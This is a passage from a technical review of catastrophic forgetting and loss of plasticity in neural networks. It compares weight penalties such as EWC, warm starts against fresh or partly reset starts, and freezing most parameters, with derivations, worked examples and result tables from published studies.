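The wider networks forgot less and learned each new task slightly better. Adding layers did not help. On CIFAR-100, a 28-layer network forgot more than a wider 10-layer network with about as many parameters.

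To explain the effect of width, the paper uses a bound without curvature. If training on a task moves the weights a distance $D$, then

$$\text{rise in the old loss}\;\le\; D\times\big(\text{steepest slope of the old loss within distance } D\big).$$

A shorter move would lower this limit. In both series, the wider networks ended closer to their first-task weights, relative to the size of those weights. Their gradients for different tasks were also closer to perpendicular and had more entries near zero. Either of these differences could also reduce forgetting, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of distance.

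Very wide networks move little because they can share the work among many units. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\phi(v_i^\top x),$$

where $v_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose that training has to change the output by 1. If each $v_i$ moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, each unit changes the output by about $1/m$, and the $m$ changes add up to about 1. With 100 times as many units, each one needs to move only a tenth as far. In the limit of infinite width the units' responses to an input hardly change at all, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to the "rich" training in which a network learns new features.

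The relative distance can shrink with width while the absolute distance stays the same. In this example, the weights move about $\sqrt{m\times 1/m}=1$ in total at any width, while the length of the starting weights grows as $\sqrt m$. The bound contains the absolute distance, so the measured fall in relative distance supports the explanation less than it first appears to. A lazy network can still forget, since linear models with fixed features do.

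Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, questioned whether networks of practical width are lazy. They confirmed that forgetting and relative distance both fall with width in small two-layer networks. In deeper image classifiers, width reduced forgetting when training was brief, but not when training on each task continued to high accuracy. With this longer training, the weights of wider networks still moved a long way relative to their starting size.

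Wenger and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit after brief training mainly to lower accuracy on each new task, which left less to forget. That doesn't fit the CIFAR-100 results in the table, where the widest network had the highest current-task accuracy. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offer the better explanation that longer training takes a network out of the lazy regime. When they repeated the experiment, longer training with fairly large learning rates did make the networks less lazy.

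They also separated the effect of width from that of laziness by comparing two ways of scaling a network. Under the usual scaling, wider networks train more lazily, while the alternative keeps the amount of feature learning the same at every width. On CIFAR-10 divided into several tasks, forgetting fell as width increased under the usual scaling but not under the alternative. Width therefore seems to have helped by making training lazier, not by adding capacity.

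Graldi and colleagues then varied the amount of feature learning directly, with a number $\gamma_0$ that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and rose sharply beyond it. The networks with the least feature learning forgot little but learned each task poorly. Average accuracy was best at $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 at every width. When the same kind of network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning was always better.

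The exception was when each task had many classes. Features from the first task were then useful for later ones, and the network changed them less afterwards. Forgetting fell again at high levels of feature learning, and extra width also helped. Good starting features can therefore give some of the protection against forgetting that lazy training gives, without preventing the network from learning those features.

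### Penalties on movement

The most direct way to restrict movement is to add a penalty to the new task's loss. The plain squared penalty is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty strength. It differs from weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero and not towards their old values. As Karpel and colleagues note, a strength near zero amounts to training on the new task alone, while a very large one leaves the new task almost no influence. The best strength depends on, among other things, the number of tasks.

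Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method. It gives each weight its own importance $F_i$:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, hence "elastic".

The formula comes from a probabilistic argument. In principle, a probability distribution over the weights could preserve what the old examples implied about them after the examples are gone. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the old weights. The importance $F_i$ sets how narrow the distribution is for weight $i$. The negative logarithm of this distribution gives the penalty added to the new loss.

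The importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. The estimate of $F_i$ is the squared derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to weight $i$, averaged over old examples. Near a minimum, this approximates the curvature of the old loss along that weight. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10. The importances must be estimated while the old data are still available, and the method requires storing one importance and one old value per weight.

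Both methods simplify the expansion above. A penalty of $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ would equal the forgetting expected from each change in the weights, but $H$ has $n^2$ entries for a network with $n$ weights. EWC keeps roughly the diagonal of $H$, while the plain penalty treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.

An example with two weights shows what weighting by importance could gain. Let the old task's minimum be at (0, 0), with curvature 100 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second, and let the new task's loss be $\tfrac12(\theta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(\theta_2-1)^2$, which is 1 at the start. Minimising the new loss plus each penalty gives:

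| Penalty | Final weights | Distance moved | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, strength 9 | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| EWC, strength 1 | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

With EWC the weights move seven times as far, yet the old loss rises about a fiftieth as much and the new loss is lower. The example favours EWC because the importances are exact and the curvature aligns with individual weights.

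*How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting (2021)* explains what such penalties do during training. With learning rate $\eta$, each gradient step becomes

$$\theta_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\beta F_i)\,\theta_i+\eta\beta F_i\,\theta_i^*-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the current weight and the old one. If $\eta\beta F_i$ exceeds 1, the step overshoots the old value and training can become unstable, so increasing the penalty strength may also require lowering the learning rate. The paper also finds that the usual importance estimates give too little protection to deeper layers.

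### Whether the importance weights help

The weighting was essential in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network in turn on three versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled differently. An unweighted penalty protected the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC let it learn the new tasks and retain the old. They also trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in turn, and EWC let it retain several of them. Without EWC, its total score never reached the equivalent of human-level play on one game.

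Later comparisons were less favourable to EWC. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) noted in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* that earlier work had tested the plain penalty only on short sequences of scrambled digits. They divided MNIST into five pairs of digits, tuned the strength of each penalty and measured average accuracy after all five tasks, over ten runs.

| What the network has to decide | No penalty | Plain penalty | EWC | Replay of about 1,100 old images |
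|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit of a known pair | 93.5% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Whether the digit is even or odd | 55.2% | 66.0% | 58.9% | 95.2% |
| Which of the ten digits | 19.7% | 22.5% | 19.8% | 90.8% |

The plain penalty did at least as well as EWC on all three tests. The networks in the table used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Hsu and colleagues found that plain gradient descent with no penalty scored 98.0%, 63.2% and 19.5%, so changing the optimiser helped about as much as adding EWC.

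*A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) also found that the plain penalty outperformed EWC in networks that started from pretrained weights. The results were less clear in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues, 2026), a smaller comparison using an 18-layer network and two related tasks drawn from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The plain penalty, EWC and no penalty all gave similar results. In one of the two task orders, a strong plain penalty hurt learning of the new task without improving memory of the old one, while EWC's results stayed steady at every strength tested.

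Alyamac and colleagues read this steadiness as a sign that EWC is more robust. It could also mean that the EWC penalty was too weak to matter at any of those strengths. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

Karpel and Soudry partly explain when the plain penalty is good enough. They study linear regression in which all tasks share the same ideal weights, and compare every penalty that assigns one strength to each weight. The plain penalty is the best of these exactly when every weight starts equally far from its ideal value. If only a few weights need to change, it can be arbitrarily many times worse than a penalty that leaves those few free.

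This result doesn't support EWC in particular, because the ideal penalty depends on which weights must change for the new task, while EWC measures which weights mattered for the old one. If a weight matters for both, EWC holds it in place even though learning the new task requires changing it.

### When small moves prevent learning

The main objection to this approach is that a network can avoid forgetting by keeping its weights fixed and learning nothing. Neither bound limits the loss on the new task. There may be a solution near the old weights, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect, but training will stop short of it if it is farther away than the penalty allows.

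*A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* found that, in networks trained from random weights on a series of ten tasks, penalties on weight change reduced forgetting but led to low accuracy. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization (2023)* reports a similar trade-off over 20 scrambled-digit tasks. EWC alone forgot less than EWC combined with a pull towards the initial random weights, but it learned new tasks relatively poorly.

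Supporters can reply that the approach depends on having old weights worth keeping. In the same rehearsal-free study, the penalties gave both low forgetting and high accuracy when training started from pretrained weights. A pretrained network probably already has most of the features it needs, so the new task requires only small changes to its weights. Graldi and colleagues' exception for tasks with many classes is consistent with this. The approach is therefore much more convincing for a network with broadly useful features than for one that has learned only a few narrow tasks.

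Even then, restricting movement may not be the best way to limit forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 40.4%, and EWC, which penalises movement, reached only 42.7%. The stable recipe reached 59.9% without such a penalty, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on all the tasks together.

Penalties are weakest when the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. In Hsu and colleagues' ten-digit test, EWC scored 19.8%, about what a network would score by recognising only the last two digits. Every training image in the last task shows one of those two digits, so the new loss is lower if the network never chooses the others. A penalty can slow this change, but it gives the network no examples showing how the old digits differ from the new ones. Replaying about 1,100 stored images, which took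 no more memory than the information the penalty methods store, raised accuracy to 90.8%.

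## The case for starting from new or partly reset weights

An engineer who has kept the old images needs the old weights only as a starting point. Several research groups have found that deep networks can reach higher accuracy on unseen images when training starts from new random weights, or from the old weights partly reset, than when it starts from the old weights unchanged. By contrast, in linear regression with little label noise, a warm start helps whenever the new task's ideal weights are nearer to the old ones than to zero, which is true if the new data are more examples of the same kind.

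### Training on half the images first

Ash and Adams ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They divided the training images at random into two halves, trained a network until it fitted the first half, and then continued from those weights on the whole set. For comparison, they trained a second network on the whole set from new random weights. They used an 18-layer residual network (one with connections that skip over layers), a three-layer network and logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss has no poor local minima. These are accuracies on held-out images with the Adam optimiser:

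| Images | Model | After the first half | All images, warm start | All images, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer network | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| House numbers | 18-layer network | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| House numbers | Three-layer network | 67.5% | 69.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

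The warm-started networks learned from the second half of the images, but less than they could have. On CIFAR-10, the warm-started 18-layer network gained 3.9 points from the extra images, while training from scratch on all the images gave 7.5 points more than training on half. Logistic regression lost almost nothing from a warm start.

This gap is a loss of generalisation to unseen images rather than forgetting, because the old images stayed in the training set. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, warm-started and freshly initialised networks both reached the maximum accuracy on their training images and differed only on the test images.

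Ending the first stage early did not solve the problem, because a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, continuing from the previous weights each time, the accuracy gap between warm and fresh starts grew as the data accumulated. A strong penalty on large weights raised accuracy for both, but the warm start still reached only 63.9%, compared with 72.7% for the fresh start.

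They also looked for training settings that would let warm-started networks do as well as fresh ones, combining four batch sizes from 16 to 128 with three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 in both stages. Some did, but they took about as long to train as the fresh networks, so warm-starting saved no time. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from which the second stage began. Across all settings, accuracy tended to fall as this correlation rose.

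This result fits poorly with the view that training should move the weights as little as possible, because the warm-started networks that generalised best had moved far from their starting weights. It doesn't show that moving further caused the improvement, since a high learning rate may erase the old weights and also help generalisation for other reasons. The result also has little bearing on forgetting, because training could correct any change that harmed performance on the old images.

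### Shrinking the old weights

Ash and Adams's remedy is shrink and perturb, which scales the old weights by $\lambda$ (1 for a warm start, 0 for a fresh one) and adds noise. When they added 1,000 images at a time, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as reinitialisation and made training much faster. Smaller values could give higher accuracy than reinitialisation and still save time.

Shrinking can leave a network's decisions unchanged. Take a network with $L$ layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose it has no normalisation and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda$ too, so the factors from all the layers accumulate:

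$$\text{scores}_{\lambda\theta}(x)=\lambda^{L}\,\text{scores}_{\theta}(x).$$

The class with the highest score keeps the highest score, so the network classifies every image as before. It only becomes less confident.

Lower confidence makes old and new images more equal in their effect on training. Suppose a three-layer network chooses between two classes. On an old image, the correct class leads by 5 points, so the wrong class gets a probability of 0.7%. On a new image, the correct class trails by 5 points, so the wrong class gets 99.3%. The gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to the wrong class's probability, so it is about 148 times as large for the new image. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the difference in scores shrinks from 5 to 5 × 0.6³, or 1.08. The two probabilities become 25% and 75%, and the new image's gradient is only about three times as large.

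Ash and Adams measured this kind of imbalance in warm-started networks. Gradients from new images were much larger than those from old ones, and the shrink-and-perturb method brought them closer together. They suggest that this rebalancing explains why the method works, but it is probably not the full explanation. Shrinking only the last layer and penalising confident outputs both lower confidence too, and neither closed the generalisation gap.

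Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network and so cancels much of the shrinking. In these networks, shrinking the weights also means that a gradient step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion, which amounts to a higher effective learning rate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) explores raising this rate again after a warm start as a remedy. Its rationale is that learned features may be much harder to replace than random weights, which are relatively easy to overwrite.

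Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found that a learning rate ten times higher in the second stage removed much of the gap. They conjecture that a trained network lacks the randomness that helps a new one. Early in training, noisy gradients push a network out of narrow minima, which tend to generalise poorly. A network that has already learned to ignore irrelevant details, such as background patterns, has less noisy gradients and may settle in a narrower minimum. A higher learning rate amplifies the remaining noise, which could explain why it helped, but it could also have helped by overwriting old features.

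The random noise in shrink and perturb helps as well, but adding noise without shrinking the weights is inefficient. In one of Ash and Adams's tests, an ordinary warm start reached 50.8% accuracy in 14 minutes, and a fresh start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Adding a lot of noise to the old weights raised the warm start's accuracy to 54.4% but lengthened training to 165 minutes.

Shrinking also shows that the distance weights move can fail to predict forgetting. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4 and no noise, every weight moves 60% of the way to zero. In the bias-free ReLU network, accuracy on the old task stays exactly the same, although the loss rises because its predictions are less confident. A much shorter move in another direction could change many of the network's answers.

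### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" for two problems. A network may lose the ability to fit new training data, or it may fit the data perfectly and still do worse on unseen data than a fresh network would. Berariu and colleagues treat these as separate unless someone shows they have the same cause. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks could still fit their training data, so only their generalisation was worse.

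Berariu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found that, when training with Adam, 5 to 10 passes through the first half of the data were enough to produce a gap. Dividing the data into more stages lowered the final accuracy further, especially when the stages contained different mixtures of classes. Making the network wider or deeper did not remove the gap.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on much longer sequences of tasks. The researchers paired classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make thousands of tasks such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. The tasks did not become harder over time, and each test covered only the current pair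 of classes, so the decline reflected poorer learning rather than forgetting.

A second experiment added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept the old images. At first the warm-started network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. It began to lose plasticity after 40 classes, and by the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

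Researchers have proposed several causes. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) lists three: weights that no longer contribute to the output, weights that grow so large that learning slows, and a fall in effective rank, so a layer computes fewer independent features. Many researchers also measure dormant units, whose activity is very low compared with the rest of their layer. *DASH* (2024) instead attributes most of the loss in repeated training on similar data to noise memorisation, in which a network learns details of individual training images that are irrelevant to their class.

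In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual warning signs explain poor generalisation: the size of the weights, the share of active units and the rank of the features. They trained networks first on only 10% of the images, with half of the labels replaced by random ones, and then on all the images with correct labels. None of the three measures had a consistent relationship with test accuracy. Four methods designed to help networks fit new data sped up fitting but didn't improve accuracy on unseen images. Shrink and perturb, using a mixture of 80% initial weights and 20% trained weights, improved test accuracy on every dataset.

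The way the data change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when one task gradually turns into the next. Berariu and colleagues found that moving gradually from half of CIFAR-10 to the full set did not remove the gap. These findings are compatible, because the classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment never changed, so there was no abrupt change of task to soften.

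### Whether the gap survives ordinary training

Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters the training images. Without it, their networks generalised relatively poorly however they were initialised. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (2025) repeated the comparison with augmentation and other standard methods, and found that warm starts did not harm generalisation. It reports the same result for networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned pretrained models and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

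Other experiments with augmentation suggest that the gap is often small. In *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained 18-layer networks on some of a dataset's classes and then on all of them, keeping the old images and applying the usual crops and flips. Over five datasets, an unmodified warm start ended between 0.3 points above and 2.0 points below a fresh start.

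The gap can still be substantial in harder conditions. Lee and colleagues found that augmentation helped a great deal after a first stage of training on few, badly labelled examples, but warm-started networks still performed worse than fresh ones. Dohare and colleagues combined augmentation with penalties on large weights and a learning-rate schedule, and still measured the 5% deficit on CIFAR-100 after 20 stages. The case for resetting is therefore weak after one round of training on plenty of clean data, and stronger if the network began with poor data or has been through many rounds.

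### Resetting part of a network

Berariu and colleagues tried resetting a few layers of an 18-layer network, the simplest alternative to shrinking every weight, but they had to reset most of the upper layers to close the gap. Keeping the lower layers did not make training any faster.

Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units throughout training. It eliminated the 5% deficit on CIFAR-100, whereas shrink and perturb only reduced it. Because the resets are small and frequent, the network never loses a large part of its weights at once.

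Lee and colleagues' method, Hare and Tortoise, uses two copies of a network. The hare trains in the normal way, while the tortoise's weights are a slowly changing average of the hare's:

$$\theta_{\text{tortoise}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{tortoise}}+0.001\,\theta_{\text{hare}}.$$

The hare restarts from the tortoise's weights after every ten passes through the data, and the tortoise makes the predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this hare-and-tortoise method did better than a fresh start. On Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start had done the most damage, shrink and perturb worked better. The hare-and-tortoise method also raised a game-playing system's interquartile mean score on a set of Atari games from 0.826 to 0.891.

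They repeated their comparison with storage for only 5,000 examples. Shrink and perturb's lead on Tiny ImageNet narrowed, probably because the network had fewer old images from which to relearn what the resets had erased.

Resetting whole units can also be too coarse. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, proposed resetting individual weights instead. At intervals, their method calculates

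$$|w\,g_w|$$

for each weight $w$, where $g_w$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The method then gives new random values to the weights with the lowest estimates.

They compared resetting weights with resetting units on 1,000 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The two methods worked equally well in a network with 100 units per layer. Resetting weights worked better with only 10 units per layer, or with layer normalisation (which rescales the values in a layer for each example). Layer normalisation is standard in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

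Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the old images. The warm-started network finished almost 10 points behind one retrained from scratch. Changing the layer normalisation reduced the gap to 4 points, and resetting weights reduced it further but did not close it. The researchers expect that the resets would make forgetting worse if the old images were not kept, because the method erases weights that matter little to the current task even if an earlier task depends on them.

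### Resets that stay near the old weights

More recent methods are designed to restore plasticity with as little change as possible. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* focuses on pretrained weights close to zero, because changing them is less likely to affect what the network has learned.

Han and colleagues turned the choice of reset into an optimisation problem. For each weight matrix $W$, their method, FIRE, looks for

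$$\min_{\widetilde W}\|W-\widetilde W\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^\top\widetilde W=I .$$

The first part keeps the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. The condition requires the columns of the new matrix to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1, which is approximately true of many good random initialisations. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that weights close to this condition limit the sharpness of the loss, prevent dormant units and keep the features varied.

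The exact solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The solution keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1. FIRE approximates it by first dividing $W$ by its overall length and then repeating the step

$$X\leftarrow 1.5X-0.5\,XX^\top X .$$

Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A final rescaling keeps the layer's outputs at a suitable size.

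Han and colleagues trained networks on 10% of the images and then on all of them, without augmentation. FIRE gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but DASH was more accurate on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer. DASH shrinks weights by different amounts, depending on how well their direction agrees with the gradient of the loss. In a timing test, each reset took 69 seconds with DASH and 0.06 seconds with FIRE.

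When Han and colleagues added data in ten stages, accuracy fell sharply after each full reset or DASH reset but only slightly after FIRE, which also moved the weights less than DASH or shrink and perturb did. Staying near the old weights therefore seems to help a network keep its abilities through a reset. It can't be the only factor, since shrink and perturb also avoided the sharp drops despite moving the weights further than FIRE. Han and colleagues tested FIRE only with the old data available, so its effect on forgetting without those data is unknown.

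### Continuing to train language models

Dohare and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model from scratch may cost millions of dollars, which makes the choice of starting weights especially important. Han and colleagues trained a small model of about 100 million parameters, first on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of those articles and web pages.

A full reset did not beat continuing from the old weights, even though the old articles remained in the training data. The gap narrowed when the first stage was longer, which is consistent with the old weights gradually losing plasticity. FIRE did better than either. Language models may depend more on what they have already learned than the image classifiers did, though one small model is limited evidence.

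Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell. Training on the eight languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but with enough further training, every model began to learn it less well.

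The decline began later in larger models. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the number of language tasks before it starts is approximately

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.827}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolated to a model with one billion parameters, more than three times the size of the largest model tested, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

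Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. None of the usual warning signs explained the results. For example, the 12-million-parameter model declined the most, even though its share of dormant units stopped rising early.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared each model with the same model after its first cycle, not with a newly initialised one, so their study does not show that a fresh start would have been better. A model can learn Vietnamese more slowly than it once did and still learn it much faster than a model that has never seen any language. The effect was also small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it.

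### What a good warm start saves

The strongest argument against reinitialisation is the extra computation it takes when the old weights are already available. Verwimp and colleagues measured this by counting how many further training steps the old network needed to match a fresh network's final accuracy on old and new classes together. They did not count the computation already spent on the old network.

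Their main example was a network trained on 70 CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100. A newly initialised network reached 65.9% accuracy. They tried several changes to the warm start, including a penalty that pulls the weights towards their original random values and a sampling rule that shows the easiest and hardest old images less often.

| Warm start | Best accuracy | Speed compared with a fresh start |
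|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.3% | Never matches it |
| Shrink and perturb | 66.4% | 1.2 times as fast |
| Altered sampling of old images | 66.7% | 1.3 times as fast |
| Pull towards the original random weights | 68.6% | 1.7 times as fast |
| All three changes | 69.5% | 1.8 times as fast |
| All three, with a learning-rate schedule a quarter as long | 68.3% | 5.3 times as fast |

The most effective single change pulls the weights towards their random starting values, the opposite of a penalty that keeps them near the old task's solution. If the network loses some of what it learned, it can relearn it because the old images are in the training set.

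Some of these changes also help fresh networks, so the last row overstates the saving. The full method was 4.3 times as fast as a fresh network with the same pull towards its random starting weights. A fresh network never reached the target accuracy on the shorter schedule, so being able to use that schedule is an advantage of the warm start. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of up to 2.7 times. On four other image datasets, the method with a half-length schedule was 2.2 to 3.1 times as fast as an unmodified fresh start.

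The saving depends on how much of the final task the old network has already been trained on. When it had been trained on 90 of the 100 classes, the quickest version was 4.5 times as fast as the stronger from-scratch baseline. When it had been trained on only 30, that version never matched the baseline, but a version with a half-length schedule was still 2.3 times as fast. The advantage also lasted over repeated updates. Verwimp and colleagues started with 50 classes and added five at a time until they reached 100, and at every stage the updated network needed less new computation to match one retrained from scratch.

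## The case for freezing most parameters when tasks are close

Some of what a network learned on an old task may be useful for the new one. If an engineer can tell which weights hold that knowledge, freezing them keeps it intact. Training then changes fewer weights, so the network has less capacity to fit noise.

*Generalization Performance of Transfer Learning* (Ju, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of reusing weights learned on an old task. Its linear regression model has some features common to both tasks and others specific to each. Frozen training copies the common weights unchanged and trains only the task-specific ones, while the other method uses the common weights as the starting point for further training, as a full update does. Dar and Baraniuk (2020) had already analysed a linear model in which some of the new task's weights stay fixed at their values from the old task.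 They expressed its error in terms of the number of examples, the numbers of free and transferred weights, and the relation between the tasks.

Both analyses concern error on the new task. He and colleagues use a similar two-block model to calculate forgetting as well, and conclude that freezing gives lower error and less forgetting when tasks are close in parameter space.

### Forgetting with a frozen block

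In the two-block model, an input has a shared part $x$ and a task-specific part $z$, and task $i$ has the output

$$y=x^\top u_i+z^\top q_i+\text{noise}.$$

The shared block $u_i$ contains $p$ ideal weights, and the task-specific block $q_i$ contains $p_i$ ideal weights. The old task has $n_1$ examples and the new task has $n_2$. As in the single-block model, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and training continues until the model fits every example.

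Training on the old task changes both blocks and produces $\hat u_1$ and $\hat q_1$. Both rules start the new task from these weights, but frozen training changes only $\hat q_1$.

A frozen block affects training even though it doesn't change. Its weights are usually imperfect for the new task, so its contribution to each output is wrong by $x^\top(u_2-\hat u_1)$. The trained block can't see $x$. From its point of view these errors are random, just like noise in the labels, and it fits them in the same way. The variance of this combined noise, when the old task has no label noise of its own, is

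$$\eta=r\|u_2\|^2+(1-r)\|u_2-u_1\|^2+\sigma^2,\qquad r=1-\frac{n_1}{p+p_1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a variance, not the learning rate. The first term arises because the old task's examples left part of the shared block undetermined. The second comes from differences between the tasks' ideal shared weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the new labels.

If the trained block has more than $n_2+1$ weights, expected forgetting under frozen training is

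$$\frac{n_2}{p_2}\|q_2-q_1\|^2-\frac{n_2}{p_2}\,r\|q_1\|^2+\frac{n_2\,\eta}{p_2-n_2-1}.$$

The first two terms are the damage and improvement from the single-block formula, confined to the task-specific block. The last term is the harm from fitting noise, which here includes the errors of the frozen block. There is no term for damage to the shared weights because they don't change.

For a full update, the earlier two-task formula applies to both blocks together. Its damage and improvement terms have the factor $n_2/(p+p_2)$ instead of $n_2/p_2$, so both are smaller. A full update spreads the change over all the weights, while frozen training changes only a few.

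### The best number of weights to train

He and colleagues derive an "optimal parameter update magnitude" that minimises forgetting. The quantity they optimise is $p_2$, the number of trainable parameters, and not the distance that training moves them. Let

$$\xi=r\|q_1\|^2-\|q_2-q_1\|^2 .$$

This is the possible improvement in the task-specific block minus the damage from the difference between the tasks. Forgetting under frozen training is then

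$$n_2\left[\frac{\eta}{p_2-n_2-1}-\frac{\xi}{p_2}\right].$$

Increasing $p_2$ reduces the harm from noise but also dilutes the improvement. If $\eta$ and $\xi$ stay constant, the derivative with respect to $p_2$ is zero when

$$\frac{\xi}{p_2^2}=\frac{\eta}{(p_2-n_2-1)^2}.$$

Taking square roots and solving for $p_2$ gives

$$p_2=\frac{(n_2+1)\sqrt\xi}{\sqrt\xi-\sqrt\eta},$$

and substituting this back gives the minimum forgetting,

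$$-\frac{n_2}{n_2+1}\left(\sqrt\xi-\sqrt\eta\right)^2 .$$

The solution requires $\xi>\eta>0$. With 49 new examples, $\xi=0.36$ and $\eta=0.04$, the best number of trainable weights is 50 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 75. Expected forgetting is then −0.157, so training on the new task improves performance on the old one on average.

These values could come from two identical, noise-free tasks whose task-specific block has nine times the squared length of the shared block. In that case, the model gives the following results for trained blocks of different sizes:

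| Trained weights | Forgetting | Squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| 55 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 60 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| 75 | −0.16 | 0.31 |
| 100 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| 200 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

Among the blocks with more weights than examples, those with more trainable weights move a shorter distance. Ranking these updates by "update magnitude" would therefore give opposite orders depending on whether the term meant the number of trainable weights or the distance moved.

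The table also shows that 75 is the best choice only among blocks with more than $n_2+1$ weights. He and colleagues treat blocks with fewer weights than examples separately. There the new examples determine the whole trained block, and forgetting becomes

$$-\xi+\frac{p_2\,\eta}{n_2-p_2-1}.$$

With 10 trained weights this is −0.35, which is better than at the supposed optimum. A very small block, like a large one, avoids the sharp rise in harm from noise near $p_2=n_2$.

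If $\xi \le \eta$, the harm from noise exceeds the improvement for every block with $p_2 > n_2+1$. Forgetting is therefore positive and falls towards zero as $p_2$ grows, so no finite $p_2$ in this range is best. If $\eta = 0$, noise does no harm and the improvement is largest with the fewest weights, so the best block is the smallest one allowed.

### What changes when the boundary moves

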